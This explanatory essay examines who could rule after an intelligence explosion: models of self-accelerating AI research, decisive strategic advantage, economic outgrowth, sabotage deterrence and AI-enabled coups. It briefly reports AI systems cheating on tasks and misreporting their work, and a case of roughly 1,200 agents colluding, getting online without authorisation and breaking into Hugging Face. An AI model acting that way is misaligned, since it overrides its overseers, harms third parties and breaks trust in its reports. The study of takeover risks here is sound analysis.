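# Who would rule after a technological singularity: political control and the concentration of power

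## What is a technological singularity, and why would it be a political problem?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines drive progress so fast that ordinary forecasting and institutions fail. In most accounts, it results from an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so compress years of progress into months or less. If the loop ran far enough, it would produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. None of this has happened. A singularity would be a political problem because whoever directed such systems might no longer need the soldiers, officials and workers that every government so far has depended on.

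The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell "us" how to keep it under control, but he did not specify there which people "us" included.

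The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". He chose it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) because he expected "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought Good's proviso naive, because an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Keeping people in charge of such a machine is the problem of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue its makers' aims. The question of which people would rule arises mainly if alignment works well enough for someone to control the system.

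### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Good's argument shows that a loop could exist, but not that it would accelerate. Each improvement in AI might be harder to find than the last, and a growing machine workforce might only just keep up with the rising difficulty, or fall behind. The fullest recent treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose more than twenty authors include academic researchers and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a better program can be used for further research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

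Their model has two main quantities. *A* is the quality of AI software, and *E* is the effective amount of research labour. Software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*: software that runs twice as efficiently allows twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* then varies with A^(λ−β), and everything turns on the ratio r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort". Roughly, each doubling of research labour buys *r* doublings of software quality. If *r* is below 1, a doubling of the workforce buys less than a doubling of quality, the next round is weaker, and progress fades. At exactly 1 progress continues at a steady rate. Above 1 every round is faster than the one before.

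Chan and colleagues take their values for *r* from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates, which are based on the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the inputs across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

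The result is uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values of *r* below 1. The historical data come from years in which computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the added computing power, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates also measure research labour only by a proxy, the number of people publishing in a subfield. Most of them ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Whatever its current value, *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve without limit on fixed hardware.

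Diminishing returns are the first of four frictions in the paper, and the only one that *r* accounts for. The second is a shortage of computing power or data. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they must. Data is less of a problem in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate attempts and check them, than in biology, where checking may require slow laboratory work. The third friction is tasks that are hard to automate and hold up everything else. In one model, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but there are no good data on which tasks those would be. The fourth is the time that training takes, which can be three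 months or more for a large run. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues more broadly that a more intelligent experimenter cannot make an experiment run faster. He grants that this limit is weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is largely digital.

### How much AI research machines do already

The calculation above starts from full automation, which no company has reached, but automation has increased greatly over the past two years. Anthropic reports, in figures collected by Chan and colleagues, that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems can now complete research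 tasks that take a human expert hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where the standard for acceptance is lower than at the main conference.

These are mostly companies' accounts of themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of its share of progress, because research involves more than writing code. GPT-6, OpenAI's newest flagship, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level at which the loop would sustain itself,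 but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They add that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. Those extrapolations assume that the current trend continues, and projects that take months may differ from those that take hours in ways other than length.

### How many workers one company could run

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much labour a company would command if its AI matched human experts across the board. The report supposes that by 2030 a single company could have enough chips to perform about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates of the computation that a human brain performs run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, so the chips could run between a million (10^23 /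 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 / 10^13) human-equivalent workers. The report's headline illustration of 1 to 10 billion copies is at the top of this range and assumes that a brain needs only 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second. Because machines can also work around the clock, about five times the hours of a human employee, those copies would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers.

Both inputs are uncertain. The 10^23 is a projection that depends on how much money companies raise, how many chips factories can make and how much electricity is available. If it is off by a factor of ten, so is the answer. The brain figure adds far more uncertainty, because its range spans a factor of ten thousand. Experts have disagreed about it for decades. Vinge recalled a 1992 workshop at which one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected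 that the gap might be as much as a factor of ten billion. The division also assumes that AI will get as much useful work out of each operation as a brain does, which is not guaranteed, and that every chip will run AI workers, with none reserved for training new models or for experiments.

Chan and colleagues provide a check on this estimate by starting from the output of AI models rather than from the brain. AI models produce text in small units called tokens, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power today to generate on the order of 10^13 of them a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that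 expert-level AI would need about as much computing power as today's systems, which may be too generous. Still, the ranges from the two methods overlap, and even a million would far exceed the thousands of researchers whom the leading companies now employ. It is harder to say what such a workforce could achieve, because ten million researchers may duplicate one another's efforts and cannot all work at once on problems that have to be solved in sequence.

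### Why rulers have needed people

The size of that workforce matters politically as well as economically, because until now nobody has been able to rule alone. A dictator needs soldiers to fire, clerks to process orders, and farmers and engineers to keep the country fed and running. Any of them can refuse, stall, strike or defect. Their cooperation need not be willing, but the ruler has to secure it somehow, which gives these people some power even in states without elections.

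The sociologist Michael Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* (vol. 1, 1986) divides power into four kinds by source. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and exchange, military power from organised force, and political power from the state's capacity to regulate life across a territory. People can often use one kind to gain another, as when a rich man funds a party, but the four are surprisingly separate in practice. The same rich man commands no troops, and a general may have no civilian following.

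All four kinds of power have depended on human labour. Ideological power has needed preachers, teachers and journalists, and political power has needed tax collectors, judges and police. Forethought worries that AI could take over the labour behind all four at once while obeying a single person. Replacing soldiers and manual workers would require robots as well as software. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to own and operate, and that this could drop below $1 once factories make them in large numbers, though robots would need significant technical progress before they could match people at all tasks. Ideological power fits the pattern least well, because even if machines replace the people who persuade, an audience still has to believe. But a ruler who no longer needed the audience's work or obedience would have less reason to care whether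 it believed.

This kind of replacement could also happen through slow automation, which would weaken the same dependence over decades. An intelligence explosion would do so in months and might also put the leader far ahead of everyone else.

Rapid technological change is a political problem because political institutions cannot speed up to match it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In the paper's thought experiment, the events of the twentieth century happen ten times faster, so the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within a day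 would probably have been different and riskier. Legislatures, courts and elections run on fixed schedules, and people need time to understand what a new technology does before they can decide who should be allowed to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence among the dangers of such a period, along with the more familiar danger of a takeover by the AI itself.

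The other danger is the gap between the leader and those behind it. Courts restrain presidents and rival states restrain each other, but Chan and colleagues argue that such checks hold only while no actor can think and act far more effectively than the rest. They also give reasons why the gap might never open. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics or computer hacking, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. The technology could also spread, and laboratory work, supply chains and regulation could slow the work of turning clever ideas into usable power.

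### One centre of power or several

Such a period might end in a singleton or a multipolar order. A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which could be a dictator, a single state, a democratic world government or an AI. In a multipolar order, several independent actors hold comparable power, as the great powers do now. Those actors could all be despots, each with a loyal machine workforce, so the number of centres of power in the world doesn't determine how many people have a say within each one.

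Writers drew political conclusions from the idea of superhuman machines long before they had any systems to examine, and the earliest of these conclusions was optimistic. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this "a possible route to world government" and guessed the date as 1978.

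Vinge was gloomier, arguing that laws against superhuman AI would fail even if every government feared it. He thought each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else builds superhuman AI first. He considered enhancing human minds instead, and reported a reviewer's objection that this would create "a rather sinister elite". He also repeated the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

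Later writers developed these asides into full arguments. Bostrom argued in 2006 that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which could be good or bad, and in 2014 that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a large enough lead to form one. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, and that the two sides would fight a war that killed billions. In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan feared a totalitarian world government that new technology would help make permanent.

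## Could a lead in AI become control over the rest of the world?

Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build superintelligence might end up ruling the world if it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compared the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technological races, the head start usually ran from a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts "minutes, hours, or days", the leader will finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to catch up by copying and spying. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

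Someone who could dominate the world might still choose not to. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom thought that human organisations hold back partly because a bid for domination is risky and many people have to agree to it. He thought a superintelligent AI would have fewer such reasons to hold back. A person commanding a loyal machine workforce would be somewhere between the two, perhaps as afraid of failure as a human organisation but with fewer colleagues to persuade.

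### Months of lead and years of capability

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could pull far enough ahead to take over the world even if takeoff lasted years. Many people who expected a takeoff that slow had concluded otherwise. He assumed that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. In the industrial era, he argued, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have beaten the rest of the world combined. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years, and leads of that size are common in technology. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but a company with patient investors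 has far fewer people to keep quiet than a national economy. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that his original argument "was wrong" because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. He compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind pushing both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds collapses. The wind represents research that everyone can read, which might supply 90% of a leading project's new ideas. For such a project, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a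 three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

The economist Robin Hanson had been making a broader objection since his 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that most innovation consists of many small gains, made in many places and spread through trade and imitation, so a project that started small could overtake the world only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. This describes ordinary technology well, but it fits less well if an intelligence explosion happens inside one company. No company is in that position yet. If one were, its automated researchers, perhaps millions of them, would produce most of the ideas it used, and it would not need to publish any.

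Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, counting the gains from both software and additional chips. The paper also estimates about a 40% chance of three years' progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated.

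Suppose two projects are four months apart and the leader fully automates its research. Over the next four months, the leader makes three years' progress at the old pace, while its rival makes four months' worth. When the rival automates its own research, the leader is three years ahead in capability but only four months ahead in time. Which lead matters depends on what the leader is trying to do. If a fight took place during those months, the leader would have technology up to three years more advanced. If it needed to build shipyards or power stations, it would have a head start of only four months. The capability gap would also close if the leader's progress slowed as its software approached the limits of its hardware.

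The probabilities are judgments, and the model behind them is elaborate. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a commenter complained that the model's "level of complexity and seeming-rigor" was out of proportion to the evidence. One input, for instance, is how far AI could surpass human learning before it hit a ceiling, and the paper can only reason about that from a few ways an ideal learner might do better than a person.

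Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This small gap is evidence against a lasting monopoly while progress continues at its present pace. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because four months is also the head start in the example above. The estimate covers only released models, so it excludes any that the leaders are using privately. The leaders also sell access to their models, which lets followers train on the answers, but a company intent on domination could stop selling it.

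### Weapons, hacking and blocked rivals

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists several ways a major power with superintelligence might dominate the others. It might develop weapons that change the strategic balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did. It might prevent other countries from building powerful AI, outgrow them economically, or take control of solar energy in space. Chan and colleagues add that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace.

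Cyber operations would probably come first, because an AI system can test a hacking tool in seconds and copy it at almost no cost, while testing a new missile requires building and flying it. Luuk quantified his point about the speed of experiments by simulating agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. He assumed that physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones. Even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. This gap mostly restates the assumption, though the assumption is fair for aircraft or explosives. He also found that compulsory authorisation steps slowed the most intelligent agents most, reducing a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one in the digital setting from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

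AI systems can already break into computer networks. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a security test coordinated, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Disabling the armed forces of a major power would be much harder, because they keep many critical systems off the internet and can fall back on people with radios.

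Taking control by force would also require preventing nuclear retaliation. The leader would have to locate nearly all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers at once, intercept the missiles that survived, or cut the chain of command before anyone ordered a launch. Superintelligence might make one of these feasible. But the leader could not rehearse the full operation, and even if the plan were 98% effective, retaliation might still destroy several of the leader's cities. A cautious ruler might therefore never attempt it despite a large technological lead, though a reckless one might try before the lead was large enough.

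A leader could try to keep rivals from building comparable AI while its own advantage grew, which would demand less than defeating their armies. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. But TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, so America's own lead depends on factories and suppliers that its government does not control. Allies with that leverage could demand a share in whatever the leader builds.

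### Outgrowing everyone else

Unlike the other routes, economic growth doesn't require the leader to attack anyone or break any international norm. Suppose a country produces 26% of the world's output and grows 30% a year while everyone else grows 3%. It would pass 90% of the world's output in about 14 years. The two growth rates come from Davidson (2021), *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which contrasts the world economy's growth of about 3% a year since 1900 with "explosive" growth of 30%. The ratio of the leader's output to the rest of the world's starts at 26/74, or 0.35, and must reach 90/10, or 9, which is a nearly 26-fold increase. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03 = 1.26 each year, which compounds to roughly 26 over 14 years.

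The answer depends heavily on how fast the rest of the world grows. If everyone else grew 20% a year, the same process would take about 40 years, and if they matched the leader, its share would not change. The answer depends just as much on whether 30% growth is possible. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine counterarguments and judged such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but found high confidence unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how much physical bottlenecks in production would slow it. The research organisation RAND simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found a much smaller effect, with AI agents adding 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. A country growing 6.8% a year while the rest of the world grew 3% would need about 90 years to reach the same share.

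In the example the leader simply has a faster growth rate, and it keeps it for 14 years. Tom Davidson looked for a reason why it might in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present a bigger economy does not grow faster merely because it is bigger, since it cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. An economy run by AI and robots could, because more output would buy more chips and machines, which would do more work and produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy expanded. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

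Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

in which *Y₀* is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. Under this formula the growth rate is proportional to output. If one country starts out twice as large as another, its output heads towards infinity at the moment when the smaller country's has merely doubled. Real economies would hit physical limits long before that, but a modest difference in size could become an enormous one on the way.

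That calculation ignores trade between countries. Because countries trade, the relevant unit is the trading bloc. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to win this way. Davidson thinks a leading country might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

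A country with more than half of world output still could not just stop trading, because no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the United States would have to work out how to make the most advanced chipmaking machines before it could produce more of the chips that its growth depended on. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third and leaves the American share unchanged. If the economy were doubling every year or faster, a determined government might accept that loss, or it could threaten a break to get favourable terms. This works only if the country can quickly replace what it used to import, and the growth that would make the loss bearable also needs chips.

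The objection that Davidson himself finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. OpenAI made its early reasoning model, o1, much easier for others to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its results. A buyer can take apart an exported robot to learn how it works. American AI companies would also have a strong commercial incentive to share their technology, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. They could earn a great deal by instructing workers in, say, Germany on how to use existing machines to build better ones, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies for years.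 Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Leaks and spying may not spread technology fast enough for rivals to catch up. A commenter in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that they happen at an ordinary human pace, so a country in the middle of an intelligence explosion could move on before rivals had made use of what they stole. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. The argument is stronger for a robot industry built in secret than for one that trades and employs people all over the world. A small nation would also have to import most of what it needed, which would make it especially vulnerable to a blockade.

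Davidson thinks the most likely version of this outcome is that a US-led bloc extends its export controls and outgrows the authoritarian countries. Many governments would then share the dominant position, which is very different from one person holding it. But the bloc's members would have reason to worry about being left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A common ideology or binding commitments might prevent this. Davidson also notes that a small group that had seized the leading country could use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, and could then block the sales that private companies would otherwise make.

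### When a lead lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for RAND of when an early lead fades and when it feeds on itself. Two economies, a leader and a follower, differ in the quality of their AI (*x* is the size of that gap), in how widely they use it (*z*) and in their stock of hardware. The gap in quality changes at the rate

dx/dt = φ + λx + βz

where φ is a temporary head start and β measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it. If imitation and diffusion dominate, λ is negative and the gap shrinks on its own. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, λ is positive and the gap widens itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Even with a negative λ the leader can pull away if wide use improves its AI enough and better AI in turn leads to much wider use, or if it keeps turning its extra income into hardware that the follower cannot afford.

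In 4,000 simulated runs, about a fifth ended in convergence. About half produced a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years, though that share ranged from 39% to 62% depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. These figures are not probabilities of real outcomes, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ. He drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs had a self-widening gap from the outset, and those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold outcomes. He derived the upper limit from assumptions about how much of an intelligence explosion's speed would stay with the leader.

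Sytsma's results on timing depend less on how often each kind of run occurs. He let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, by restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and ability to expand. In runs without an intelligence explosion, the strongest version of this response prevented a hundredfold gap 93% of the time. With an explosion under way, it did so only 12% of the time and otherwise delayed the gap by about a year. The model leaves out alliances, war and political resistance, any of which could raise or lower these figures.

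Sytsma also warns against equating economic dominance with the power to coerce. A country with 90% of world output could outspend every rival on weapons and buy a great deal of influence, but a poor country with a few hundred nuclear missiles could still refuse its orders. To rule, the leading country would have to turn its wealth into a military advantage of the kind described above, or make other countries too dependent on its products to refuse.

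### A company larger than its state

Forethought, in an appendix on whether a company could outgrow the world, calls it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one could do so lawfully, through investment and purchase. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by being the first to automate its research and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, but it would also need factories, machines and power plants. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, and a company spending $1 trillion a year could not buy most of it before its rivals caught up.

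The company would have to build equipment that builds more equipment. If it started with $1 trillion of this capital, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, the capital would have to double every month. Davidson estimated that it would double about once a year just after AI matches human workers. He has since said that a faster rate is more plausible, because the comparison should begin after a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much more capable.

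A company could outgrow its own country more easily than the world, but not by much. If the United States has about a quarter of the world's physical capital, the company would need to reach $100 trillion rather than $400 trillion, which takes seven doublings instead of nine. At one doubling a year, it would still need a seven-year monopoly, and the government could see it growing and tax it, break it up or nationalise it. Owning most of the country's factories would not give the company command of the police, and its title to those factories would depend on courts it did not run. Its best defence would be to lobby, fight antitrust cases for years and make the government so reliant on its services that intervention looked ruinous.

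In remarks that Kokotajlo quoted, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and win a war, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied in the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, helped by advanced technology, rather than fighting it. In that case, the company would need far less capital than the sums above suggest.

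### First claim on space

Forethought considers whether a leading country could gain control over the rest of the world by capturing resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. If countries claimed space resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system's resources, and the balance of power would not change. It would change if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

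A proportional division could still matter because it would last. A technological lead is temporary if technology eventually reaches its limits, since the followers then catch up. But a country that held 90% of world output during a scramble for resources in space could turn that lead into a permanent 90% share of all energy and materials. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate territory in space, though a state strong enough to take the solar system might ignore it. This route also requires rockets, factories that can work in space, and time to build them, so it is better suited to making dominance permanent than to gaining it.

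### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals who expected any of this would have a reason to act before the gap opened. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of such action could keep the peace. A state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would fear domination if the rival succeeded and disaster if the rival lost control of its AI, so it would sabotage the project. It could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. If each side knows that the others will do this, none gains by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction,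 and believe it already describes the position of the great powers. Their proposals for making it more stable include communicating clearly how states would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

The scheme requires a state to recognise a dangerous project in time. Satellites can detect a large new data centre, but not a software breakthrough on existing chips. Jason Ross Arnold made this argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state may miss the signs until it is too late to act, or misread them and attack a project that posed no threat. If an intelligence explosion brought three years' progress in four months, intelligence agencies would have to notice it, persuade their leaders and prepare an operation within weeks.

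Sabotage also has to do lasting damage. An attacker can destroy chips, but the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere and will still know how it was built. A project that has already pulled ahead could also use its AI to strengthen its cyber defences, leaving bombing as the only effective option. At RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state trying to stop an AI project would have to strike first, on the territory of a nuclear-armed rival, over research whose results were still uncertain. A leader who doubted that anyone would take that risk might race anyway. A leader who believed the threat might hide the work, spread it across many sites or put it underground, and the rival would then know even less when deciding whether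 to attack.

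## How could a small group use AI to seize a state?

Few people in a position to attempt a coup could carry one out, because they would need too many others to go along. If a plot needs 50 people and each independently complies with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With only five people, the chance is about 59%. Forethought argues that advanced AI could reduce the number of people needed to very few, perhaps one, because machines could do the others' work. A group that seized the leading country this way would also inherit whatever advantage that country had over the rest of the world.

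### Why people join a coup

Real coups succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time. The political scientist Naunihal Singh estimated in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), that there were about ten attempts a year during the Cold War and that about half succeeded. He attributes this to people not deciding independently. In *Seizing Power* (2014), he concluded from a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person tries to do what he expects the others to do. Officers fear fighting their own colleagues and ending up on the losing side, so they back whoever they think will win.

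If all 50 people in the example watched the same signs and moved together, the chance of success would be 90% instead of 0.5%. The plotters and the government therefore each have to convince people that their side is certain to win. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were losing support. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey.

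A coup can succeed without most of the army joining it. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Everyone else only had to not resist. What people privately want may have little effect on the outcome. The reviewer in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* had predicted that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed overwhelming opposition to military rule. After an exchange with Singh, the reviewer admitted that this was the wrong evidence to use.

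In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) broadly accepts Singh's theory but thinks Singh gives too little weight to ideology. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in February 1936, rebel officers seemed to be winning over undecided generals until the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. Officers who believed that the emperor was divine could not defy him, and each knew that the others believed it too. Shared beliefs can also protect a democracy, because a plotter cannot build support if every soldier assumes that the others would refuse an illegal order.

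### Why dictators need allies

A ruler who has seized power still needs other people. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose manner of exit is clear, regime insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and assassins or foreign powers removed the other 36.

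These insiders are the generals, party leaders or rich families who share power with a dictator. No court can enforce this arrangement, so they can protect their share only by threatening to overthrow him. Each time he takes a little more power without provoking a revolt, that threat becomes weaker. Svolik argues that a few dictators eventually become too strong for their allies to remove, as Stalin did after his purges. Such rulers tend to stay in power for a long time and to lose it for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, and Saddam Hussein lost power to a foreign invasion.

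A ruler whose soldiers, police and officials were obedient machines could begin with the security that Stalin took years to acquire. Svolik's figures on how dictators fell suggest that automation would remove the people who have most often brought them down, though the figures do not measure how much allies restrained dictators in office. A group of five plotters, however, would still be in danger from one another. Whoever could change the machines' instructions could get rid of the other four, and all five would know this before they started.

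### Machines that obey one person

Forethought identifies three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution it works in. In one example from Forethought's report, an army facing a hostile rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

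The head of state in this example could make his demand without planning a coup, since leaders have ordinary reasons to want staff who do as they are told. The law may not stop them. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Davidson said he thought the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control over the armed forces. But its framers did not provide for a robot army, and he was not confident that the text forbids one loyal to the president. Filan added that American courts, especially the Supreme Court, tend to favour the text of a law over its intent.

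Writing a better rule for the machines would be hard. A human soldier ordered to clear a parliament can tell that something is wrong from having lived in the country, whereas an AI system may have only the information its commander gives it. No army will want a system in a war if it refuses orders too readily, but if it obeys too readily, a false account of events or a clever legal argument could be enough to turn it against the state. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts might each claim that the law was on their side, and the designers would have had to decide beforehand whose claim the machines should accept.

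Forethought expects heavy public scrutiny and pressure to make military and government AI systems follow the law, and does not assume they will be blindly loyal by default. Systems that reliably followed the law might protect a democracy better than people do, because soldiers may waver under pressure, while 10,000 copies of one AI system could all refuse an illegal order. But if the designers made a mistake, all 10,000 might obey it. Whether 50 people will all comply is uncertain partly because they are different people, and replacing them with copies of a single system removes that protection.

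### Machines with a hidden master

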